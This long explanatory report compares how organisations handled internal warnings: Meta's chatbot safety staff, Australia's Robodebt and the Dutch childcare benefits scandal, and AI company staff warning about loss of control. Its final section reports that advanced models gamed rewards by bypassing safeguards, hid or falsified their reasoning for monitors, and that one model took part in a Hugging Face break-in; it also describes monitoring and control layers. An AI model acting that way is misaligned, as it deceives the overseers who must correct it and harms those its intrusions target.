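Unheard warnings and rejected warnings need different remedies. A company can deal with unheard warnings by giving staff a direct route to the people in charge, but this would have done little for Meta's safety staff, who already had one. Once a chief executive has refused, repeating the warning rarely helps unless the evidence changes, refusing becomes more damaging to the company, or someone else can reverse the decision. A board could do so in theory, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.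 Staff can also take the warning outside the company, although the law protects them only in some circumstances. At Meta, refusing became more damaging when reporters found out, much as Clegg had predicted.

Safety staff can be wrong to object. Their job is to look for dangers, and a company that accepted all their objections would launch very little. A decision to overrule them is easier to defend if the executive gave a reason that answers the objection. The reported reasons here were choice, non-censorship and allowing adults racier conversations. None of these is an argument against letting parents switch off a chatbot for a 14-year-old, since parental controls would have given families more choice and left adults' conversations alone. Zuckerberg may have had better reasons that nobody wrote down or that the state's lawyers did not quote.

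Employees can also find it hard to tell whether senior executives overruled a warning or never heard it. The employee who wrote about "Mark's decision" had learned of it from the leaders of the generative AI group, who themselves opposed the controls. Managers in that position can overstate what the chief executive decided, or give him a weak version of the objection. To rule this out, an investigator would need to see what Zuckerberg was told about parental controls and what he replied.

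Sinha's objection fits neither description. Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with it within weeks, yet the Journal found sexualised underage characters 14 months later. Either his view never became a working rule, or Meta had a rule and failed to enforce it against users who made such characters. Stone's defence of Zuckerberg makes the failure harder to excuse. If Zuckerberg did give that instruction in February 2024, Meta had no disagreement left to resolve and only had to carry it out.

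## Warnings inside governments about automated benefit systems in Australia and the Netherlands

Government lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands had a stronger argument than Meta's safety staff, because they could tell their colleagues that the government was breaking the law, but it made little difference. In November 2014, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that a planned method of calculating welfare debts might not fit the legislation, but the government used it from 2015 to 2019. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch benefits office, told its managers that the office had unlawfully stopped the childcare allowance of about 300 parents. Parliament first saw her memo in October 2020.

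Software had a different role in each case. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. The Dutch office used a self-learning model to select applications for checking, but Palmen's memo concerned decisions that officials had made about a whole group of parents.

### How averaging created false debts

Under Australian law, many welfare payments depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), Robodebt divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, asked the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.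 People who could not show this, or did not reply, received a demand for the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the second half. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on the benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

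| Each fortnight on benefits | True position | Position after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 (A$26,000 ÷ 26) |
| Correct benefit | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,850** |

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income across fortnights. This gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits often have uneven earnings. Someone who owed nothing could therefore have to find old payslips to prove it. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed records more than five years old, from employers that might no longer exist.

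Officials had averaged incomes for decades, but only as a last resort after asking employers and the recipient for details. These checks were slow, so the department could review only about 30,000 cases a year, while the tax data for 2013–14 produced mismatches for 260,000 people. Robodebt removed this limit by making recipients do the checking. In November 2014 Mark Withnell, the manager in charge, estimated that it would save nearly A$1 billion over four years.

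Human Services had good evidence that the method did not work. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). It summarises the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch that designed the scheme, was uneasy that the proposal was going forward without testing.

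### What happened to the 2014 advice

In June 2014 staff in the compliance branch, who were not lawyers, misread a section that allows averaging only in particular circumstances and wrote that legislation was "not a barrier". The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, asked its lawyers, who knew the legislation. They answered in November (the date given by LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers). A debt calculated by "annual smoothing", they advised, "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

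In an email of 16 January 2015, Andrew Whitecross, a manager at Social Services, strongly advised against the proposal, leaving less room for doubt than the earlier wording, "may not". Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary who received the email, later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal". Finn Pratt, who headed the department at the time, called it "excellent advice" when he read it at the Royal Commission, though he did not remember seeing it in 2015.

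Social Services sent its objections to Human Services that month. Withnell passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". By 23 January he had rewritten the description of the scheme for the minister so that it no longer mentioned averaging or a change in the law. Social Services put some of its advice back. The version that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed on 20 February stated that the proposal needed legislation, but the reason was hard to find. The version that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved the proposal that day.

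The warning reached people with authority within two months, and none of them openly overruled it. Officials removed averaging from the document but kept it in the plan. Wilson testified that she had not known Human Services would still use it. The Royal Commission accepted this, but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely because the minister wanted the proposal. The NACC later found that Withnell had intentionally misled officers in Wilson's department. Meta's staff knew that their chief executive had reportedly said no and could have taken the matter elsewhere, whereas staff at Social Services could believe their warning had succeeded.

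SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported from the hearings that Human Services sought legal advice three times in 2015 without explicitly asking whether averaging was lawful.

### Warnings after the launch

The scheme started on 1 July 2015, with staff doing part of the work by hand, and moved online a year later. In a pilot covering 2,600 people, about 60 per cent had not responded to the department, far more than assumed in the budget. People who did not respond could receive a debt calculated from averaged income. Officials drafted a brief about the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official, but a manager stopped it in November 2015. Holmes could not establish whether Campbell had heard the results another way.

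Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw in her own cases that the process did not collect the information she needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, an internal help desk and then her directors. On 25 January 2017, when newspapers were reporting many complaints about false debts, Campbell emailed all staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote to Campbell the same day to explain what had changed. Holmes found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

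Taylor was right, and few people in the department were better placed to know. As secretary, Campbell couldn't investigate every email from tens of thousands of staff, but this one contradicted a statement she had just made to the whole department. She could have checked Taylor's claim by asking somebody to compare a few old files with new ones.

The first direct request for legal advice inside Human Services also came that month, 18 months after the scheme began. On 6 January Barry Jackson, who was standing in for Campbell, asked whether averaging had a proper legal basis. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the answer because she feared it would expose the scheme to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had begun an investigation. The NACC later concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Nobody disputes that the department carried on without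 independent advice. Its own lawyers had looked for arguments for averaging and found weak ones. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer there, testified that he had raised concerns in 2017. Holmes called the department's legal advice "about as lame as you can get", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

The Ombudsman's investigation was the best chance to end the scheme early. When his staff met both departments on 16 January 2017, Social Services did not mention its 2014 legal advice. It then asked one of the lawyers who wrote that advice for a new opinion, which said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Holmes found that this second opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. When the Ombudsman asked for all the advice, the department eventually sent both opinions, but falsely said that the 2014 advice concerned an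 earlier design and that Human Services had since adjusted the process. In April the Ombudsman published a report that relied heavily on Pratt's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Ministers and officials quoted the report for years whenever someone questioned the scheme.

On 8 March 2017 the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal reached the opposite conclusion, ruling in one recipient's case that an average was not enough evidence for a debt. Human Services accepted the ruling in that case without appealing, but kept sending the same kind of demand to other people. By July Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew that at least two people with alleged debts had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor.

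Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, doubted the scheme's legality from early 2017, but her superiors refused her request for outside legal advice. A more senior colleague, Allyson Essex, then ordered it, and on 14 August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft concluding that the legislation did not permit this use of averaging. The department never had the draft finalised, and Human Services continued to raise debts for another 15 months.

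The government finally asked the Solicitor-General, its chief legal adviser, for advice in 2019, after two women had challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General replied in September that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, as APRA (2024), the Australian banking regulator, notes in its overview of the inquiry's findings.

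### The Dutch fraud findings and the risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal concerned an allowance that refunds part of what parents pay for childcare. Toeslagen, the tax service's benefits office, paid the allowance in advance and checked the details later. After a 2013 scandal in which criminals had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits, parliament demanded tougher action on fraud. The office set up a team called CAF to investigate childminding agencies suspected of helping parents to cheat. The office could stop the allowance of everybody who used a suspected agency.

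The office also interpreted the law as all or nothing. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid the last €100 of her own share might have to repay the whole €10,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could refuse her a normal repayment plan. For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation. Many of the affected parents came from immigrant families.

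From 2013 the office used a *risk model*, a separate part of the system that learned from past applications to score how likely new ones were to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, without being able to see why they had scored highly. For several years the model used Dutch citizenship as a factor. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory.

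The model influenced whom the office checked, but officials decided that parents were fraudsters or had to repay everything, following a harsh interpretation of the law. Even with a perfectly fair model, some parents would still have gone through that process. Officials had stopped the allowances of the 300 or so parents in Palmen's memo because of suspicions about one childminding agency, not because of the model. The memo was therefore a warning about how the office treated its suspects, not about an algorithm.

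### How the Palmen memo stayed hidden

Palmen was the office's coordinator for legal questions. On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled against the office in a case from the same investigation, CAF 11. Five days later, Palmen sent her memo to the management team. In it, she wrote that the office had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents, according to NL Times.

The memo advised the managers to contact the ministry of finance, and they received it by email and discussed it, according to the government's answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. They did not follow the advice on compensation. Three years later, a senior lawyer at the office wrote that the office had rejected Palmen's proposal to stop CAF 11. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo Palmen’* (2021), which the government commissioned, quotes the comment.

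One explanation is that the managers were waiting for the National Ombudsman, who was investigating the same cases. This was a fair reason to postpone the final decision on compensation, but not to keep the memo from the ministry. It no longer applied after August 2017, when the Ombudsman published a report recommending that the office apologise to the parents and compensate them. The internal memo contained the same advice, but the office still did not pay.

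Over the next three years, officials had at least five occasions to produce the memo:

| Occasion | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meeting at the ministry, June 2019 | Junior officials reportedly suggested not filing the memo, and two senior officials did not object |
| Freedom-of-information request about CAF | The tax service left the memo out of its reply |
| Advisory committee on the benefits office, 2019–20 | Its contact at the ministry learned of the memo on 9 March 2020, when the committee had almost finished, and did not send it |
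| Timeline for parliament, May 2020 | The memo was missing |
| Demand for documents from the parliamentary inquiry, 2020 | The memo was missing again |

The claim about the June 2019 meeting comes from the news outlets RTL and Trouw. PwC established that the memo was left out of the freedom-of-information reply, and the government itself gave the Tweede Kamer the reason about the committee's contact. If the memo had been filed, officials would have had to consider it whenever parliament or a member of the public asked for documents. Bad filing could explain one or two of these gaps, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of them, since many people in the tax service knew about the memo.

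Officials may have kept other records from the courts. Members of parliament asked whether a 2017 guide for new staff told them to omit the reports that started CAF cases from the lists of documents they gave to judges. The question appears on 1848.nl, a site that republishes parliamentary papers, but it is not a finding. Parents without those reports could hardly have known why the office suspected them.

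The memo was released because Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament, asked for it by description. In the covering letter, 1848.nl's *Verzoek documenten bij AO 15 oktober 2020* (2020), the state secretary called it a very critical reflection on the office's conduct but withheld Palmen's personal views on policy. Parliament received this partial version on 20 October 2020 and the full text on 4 December, according to 1848.nl's *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021).

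Later that December the parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, though he won the election two months later and stayed in office. In an answer republished by 1848.nl, the government later said it deeply regretted the lack of adequate follow-up to Palmen's advice.

### How long each government took

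| Warning | First lasting action | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014: Social Services' lawyers | November 2019: averaging alone no longer enough for a debt | 5 years |
| Early 2016: Taylor tells her supervisors | The same | Nearly 4 years |
| 25 January 2017: Taylor emails Campbell | The same | 2 years 10 months |
| 14 August 2018: Clayton Utz's draft | The same | 15 months |
| September 2019: the Solicitor-General | The same | About 2 months |
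| 13 March 2017: Palmen's memo | December 2019: first compensation for the CAF 11 parents | 2 years 9 months |

Parliament waited three years and seven months for the first version of Palmen's memo, nearly a year longer than the parents waited for compensation. The government had started paying them on the recommendation of the advisory committee, which had not seen the memo.

The Australian figures exclude the first temporary action. In January 2017 Human Services paused the online system, and from February to August it suspended averaging in some cases. Counting the pause would shorten the interval from the 2014 advice to about 26 months. But the department paused the system because of bad publicity and used the time to improve letters and the website. It then restarted the scheme with the same calculation, much as OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 after repairing a server.

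The 2014 advice also came more than seven months before the launch, unlike the other warnings. Following it would have cost the government its expected savings but harmed nobody. By 2017, admitting that averaging was unlawful would also have meant paying refunds, which had grown to hundreds of millions of dollars by 2019.

### What blocked the warnings

Government lawyers in both countries put their warnings in writing, and officials kept finding ways to avoid acting on them. In Australia, nobody at Human Services asked whether the scheme was lawful until January 2017, and then nobody finished answering. At Social Services, a draft opinion was safer for officials than a final one because it let them treat the legal position as unsettled. There are good reasons to leave an opinion in draft for a few weeks, such as a mistake about the facts, but fifteen months is too long. The *Report of the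 Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they did not.

In 2019 the Solicitor-General gave the government much the same advice as Clayton Utz had in 2018. This time the advice came from the government's most senior adviser on such questions, and a court was about to consider them.

Warnings about Australia's Robodebt scheme were unwelcome because of the money involved. Once the government had counted the scheme's savings in its budget, officials understood that stopping it would mean asking ministers to find nearly A$1 billion elsewhere. The Royal Commission described a public service under pressure to "just get it done", and some of its witnesses feared bringing bad news to their superiors. The department had also overestimated the savings, because it expected more and larger debts than there were.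 Holmes wanted any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation to go to Cabinet with the proposal, so that ministers see any legal objection before they count on the savings.

In both countries, officials also presumed that complainants were dishonest. Holmes found that fraud in the Australian welfare system was minuscule, although ministers had spoken for years as if it were common. Robodebt treated a mismatch as the recipient's fault until the recipient proved otherwise. The Dutch office treated parents as suspects because of the agency they had chosen. An official who expects claimants to cheat will also expect them to deny it, so thousands of complaints from benefit claimants had much less effect than the thousands that led OpenAI to withdraw a chatbot within days in April 2025.

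### Victims and compensation

Robodebt wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). A larger number, 433,000, received demands, for debts totalling A$1.73 billion, according to Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless*. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and agreed to a class-action settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

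Dutch victims were fewer but often lost far more. About 69,000 people applied for help, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, each of whom receives at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The average payment is over €40,000. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had also asked for additional damages for losses such as a home or a job, and 3,300 had received them, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to complete 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

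Children may have their own claims against the state. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother had faced demands over eight years. The court called the family's case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. Members of parliament asked the government about the ruling eight days later.

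The government also received internal warnings that its compensation programme was too generous. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, from seven sources, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had disregarded several internal warnings about this, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the sources are right, nearly half of the recognised parents did not qualify, and the mistake cost at least €600 million and delayed help for the real victims. After years of presuming that parents were lying, the government understandably wanted to believe them, but it could have checked the warnings without treating parents as suspects again.

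### Who was held to account

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the NACC's head, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The NACC began investigating in April 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026, 32 months after the referrals.

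The NACC found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022. SBS reported that the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their most important admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial (NACC).

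The Australian Government accepted all 56 of Holmes's recommendations, some only in principle. The NACC considers the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman to be complete. An independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill on automated government decisions in September 2026, but in November Australia still had no general law on them. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, about a tool that decides how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and assessors are not allowed to correct it.

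In the Netherlands the consequences were mainly political. In January 2021 prosecutors decided not to pursue the tax service over a criminal complaint from the finance ministry itself. Palmen later became state secretary, the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents. In September 2025 staff at the benefits office wrote an internal memo warning that victims were not getting all the relevant documents. Her ministry told RTL that the memo never reached her, according to De Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*.

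## Warnings from AI company staff about loss of control, 2023 to 2026

Some staff at AI companies warn of *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Some of them think this could kill everyone. The lawyers who warned the Australian and Dutch governments described harm that anyone with the right files could check, but loss of control has not happened yet. This makes the response interval hard to measure, because nobody can be sure which actions reduce the danger.

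### The memo to OpenAI's board

An early dispute was about the risk of theft. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and executives believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report republished by The Star.

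Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI at OpenAI, thought a government might be the next to steal from the company. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models. He says the colleagues and leaders who read it mostly found it helpful. After the breach, he sent the memo to members of the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

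Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. In a podcast interview summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said that the board "hassled leadership about security" after reading his memo, and that human resources gave him a formal warning for sending it. OpenAI fired him months later, after accusing him of leaking. NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views* reports that he had sent a document about safety preparations to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he had removed anything sensitive from the document, and that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than only warned. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, said the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation".

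Aschenbrenner says the memo was a reason for his dismissal, though not necessarily the only one, and OpenAI denies that it was a reason at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned at the time that the public had heard only Aschenbrenner's side in any detail. The earlier warning may matter more than the dismissal, and Bourgeois's statement does not address it. If OpenAI formally reprimanded him for taking a security concern to the board, that was retaliation, whatever its reasons for later dismissing him. A board can't oversee executives if it hears only what they choose to pass on, even if they reasonably dislike surprises at board meetings.

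### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the practice back to 2017. Almost nobody outside the company knew about it because those who had signed could not disclose it.

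Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years forecasting AI progress for OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. The equity he risked losing made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

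On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the clause that let the company take back equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of such terms and approved them.

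The letter followed on 4 June. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, with all the current OpenAI employees signing anonymously. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and made four requests of AI companies.

| Request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism | Dropped its own in May, before the letter |
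| Create anonymous ways to report concerns | Pointed to a hotline it had opened in April |
| Support a culture of open criticism | Said it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" |
| Do not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks | In October 2024, published a policy that forbids retaliation for raising concerns |

OpenAI had therefore taken its most concrete steps before the letter appeared. The letter's fourth request is the hardest for any company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate one employee deciding to release its secrets. OpenAI's policy is narrower, protecting reports to government agencies. Anthropic also removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones.

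People could sign without opposing AI outright. Neel Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, formerly of OpenAI, later joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. The signatories agreed that staff should be free to warn the public. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented them without charge, compared this freedom to having fire alarms in schools.

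### From the July letter to Coxon's resignation

Other insiders had already resigned publicly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

The next large appeal came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The letter asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, list Dario Amodei, Anthropic's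 chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. Because a chief executive signed it, the letter was less a warning to management than an appeal from much of the industry to the government. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it.

Jacob Coxon went further, announcing on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, working on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

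Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that the researcher thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to be careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) adds that he thought the safety work was inadequate under such pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

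Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would have to if the race continued. His argument was about incentives, so it gave an investigator no misconduct to examine.

Senior colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

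Much of this had already circulated privately. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since the Hugging Face disclosure to discuss what to do. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. A group is harder to dismiss or buy off than one person. Unlike Coxon, its members can also keep watching the company from inside.

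Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, while Mrinank Sharma's had roughly a million in two days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes much of the gap to timing, since public opinion had turned against the data centres that AI needs. He also points to research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that he was right, or that Sharma was less right.

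### What the executives proposed

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had similarly admitted in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which he wanted to become mandatory. That week, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

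On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic promised to take the essay's first step alone by giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems so they could check its safety measures and report on incidents, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Altman promised the same. Amodei also wanted companies to agree on common safety standards and supported some form of government cooperation, as NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work.

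Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023 because he thought models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Rishabh Sharma, 2026) quotes him calling the present situation "totally different". This is a respectable reason to change his mind, but it means that a warning he thought premature in 2023 persuaded him only after models had begun doing some of the things its supporters feared.

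None of the executives promised to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

### The models that staff do not want released

*Scoop*, an Axios report by Mills (24 November 2026), describes a sharper disagreement within OpenAI and Anthropic. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had already used such a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

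The sources gave two technical reasons. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models have also shown signs of hiding their reasoning, or writing a false version for whoever is monitoring them. Anonymous sources deserve some caution, but Pachocki had supported part of this under his own name, writing that OpenAI's tests showed the company's ability to rely on reading a model's chain of thought "progressively diminishing".

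Staff disagree about how to respond. Some told Mills that the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. Pachocki is closer to the first group. He called the monitoring problems "not necessarily insurmountable" and hopes to combine a model's written reasoning with readings from inside its network. He also considered GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies hope that stronger models will help solve alignment, a plan that depends on those models being trustworthy.

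A compromise between these positions is for companies to keep their best models for internal use. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since an unreleased model carried out most of it. The spokesperson said Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Several employees still feared that executives would choose profit, and felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

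### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The US government had begun to act before the July letter. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The resulting review started in August under confidential rules. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which an advocacy group published on 9 September, asked Trump to make the rules public.

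The main response since Coxon's resignation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out four layers of control:

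1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

On 3 December the White House and the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how its controls will work. They set a second deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

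The fourth layer would help with a problem like Aschenbrenner's, because a board committee would be responsible for hearing about weak security. But its reports come from the control teams and auditors, so an individual employee would still have to persuade one of them or bypass them. The Accord is also voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company picks its own examiner. None of the four layers concerns the speed of development, the subject of the July letter.

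The voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made to President Biden in July 2023 give some idea of what to expect from later promises. A year later, the companies had made progress on security and on testing models by attacking them, but less on public reporting, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Shortly before Biden left office, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said yes.

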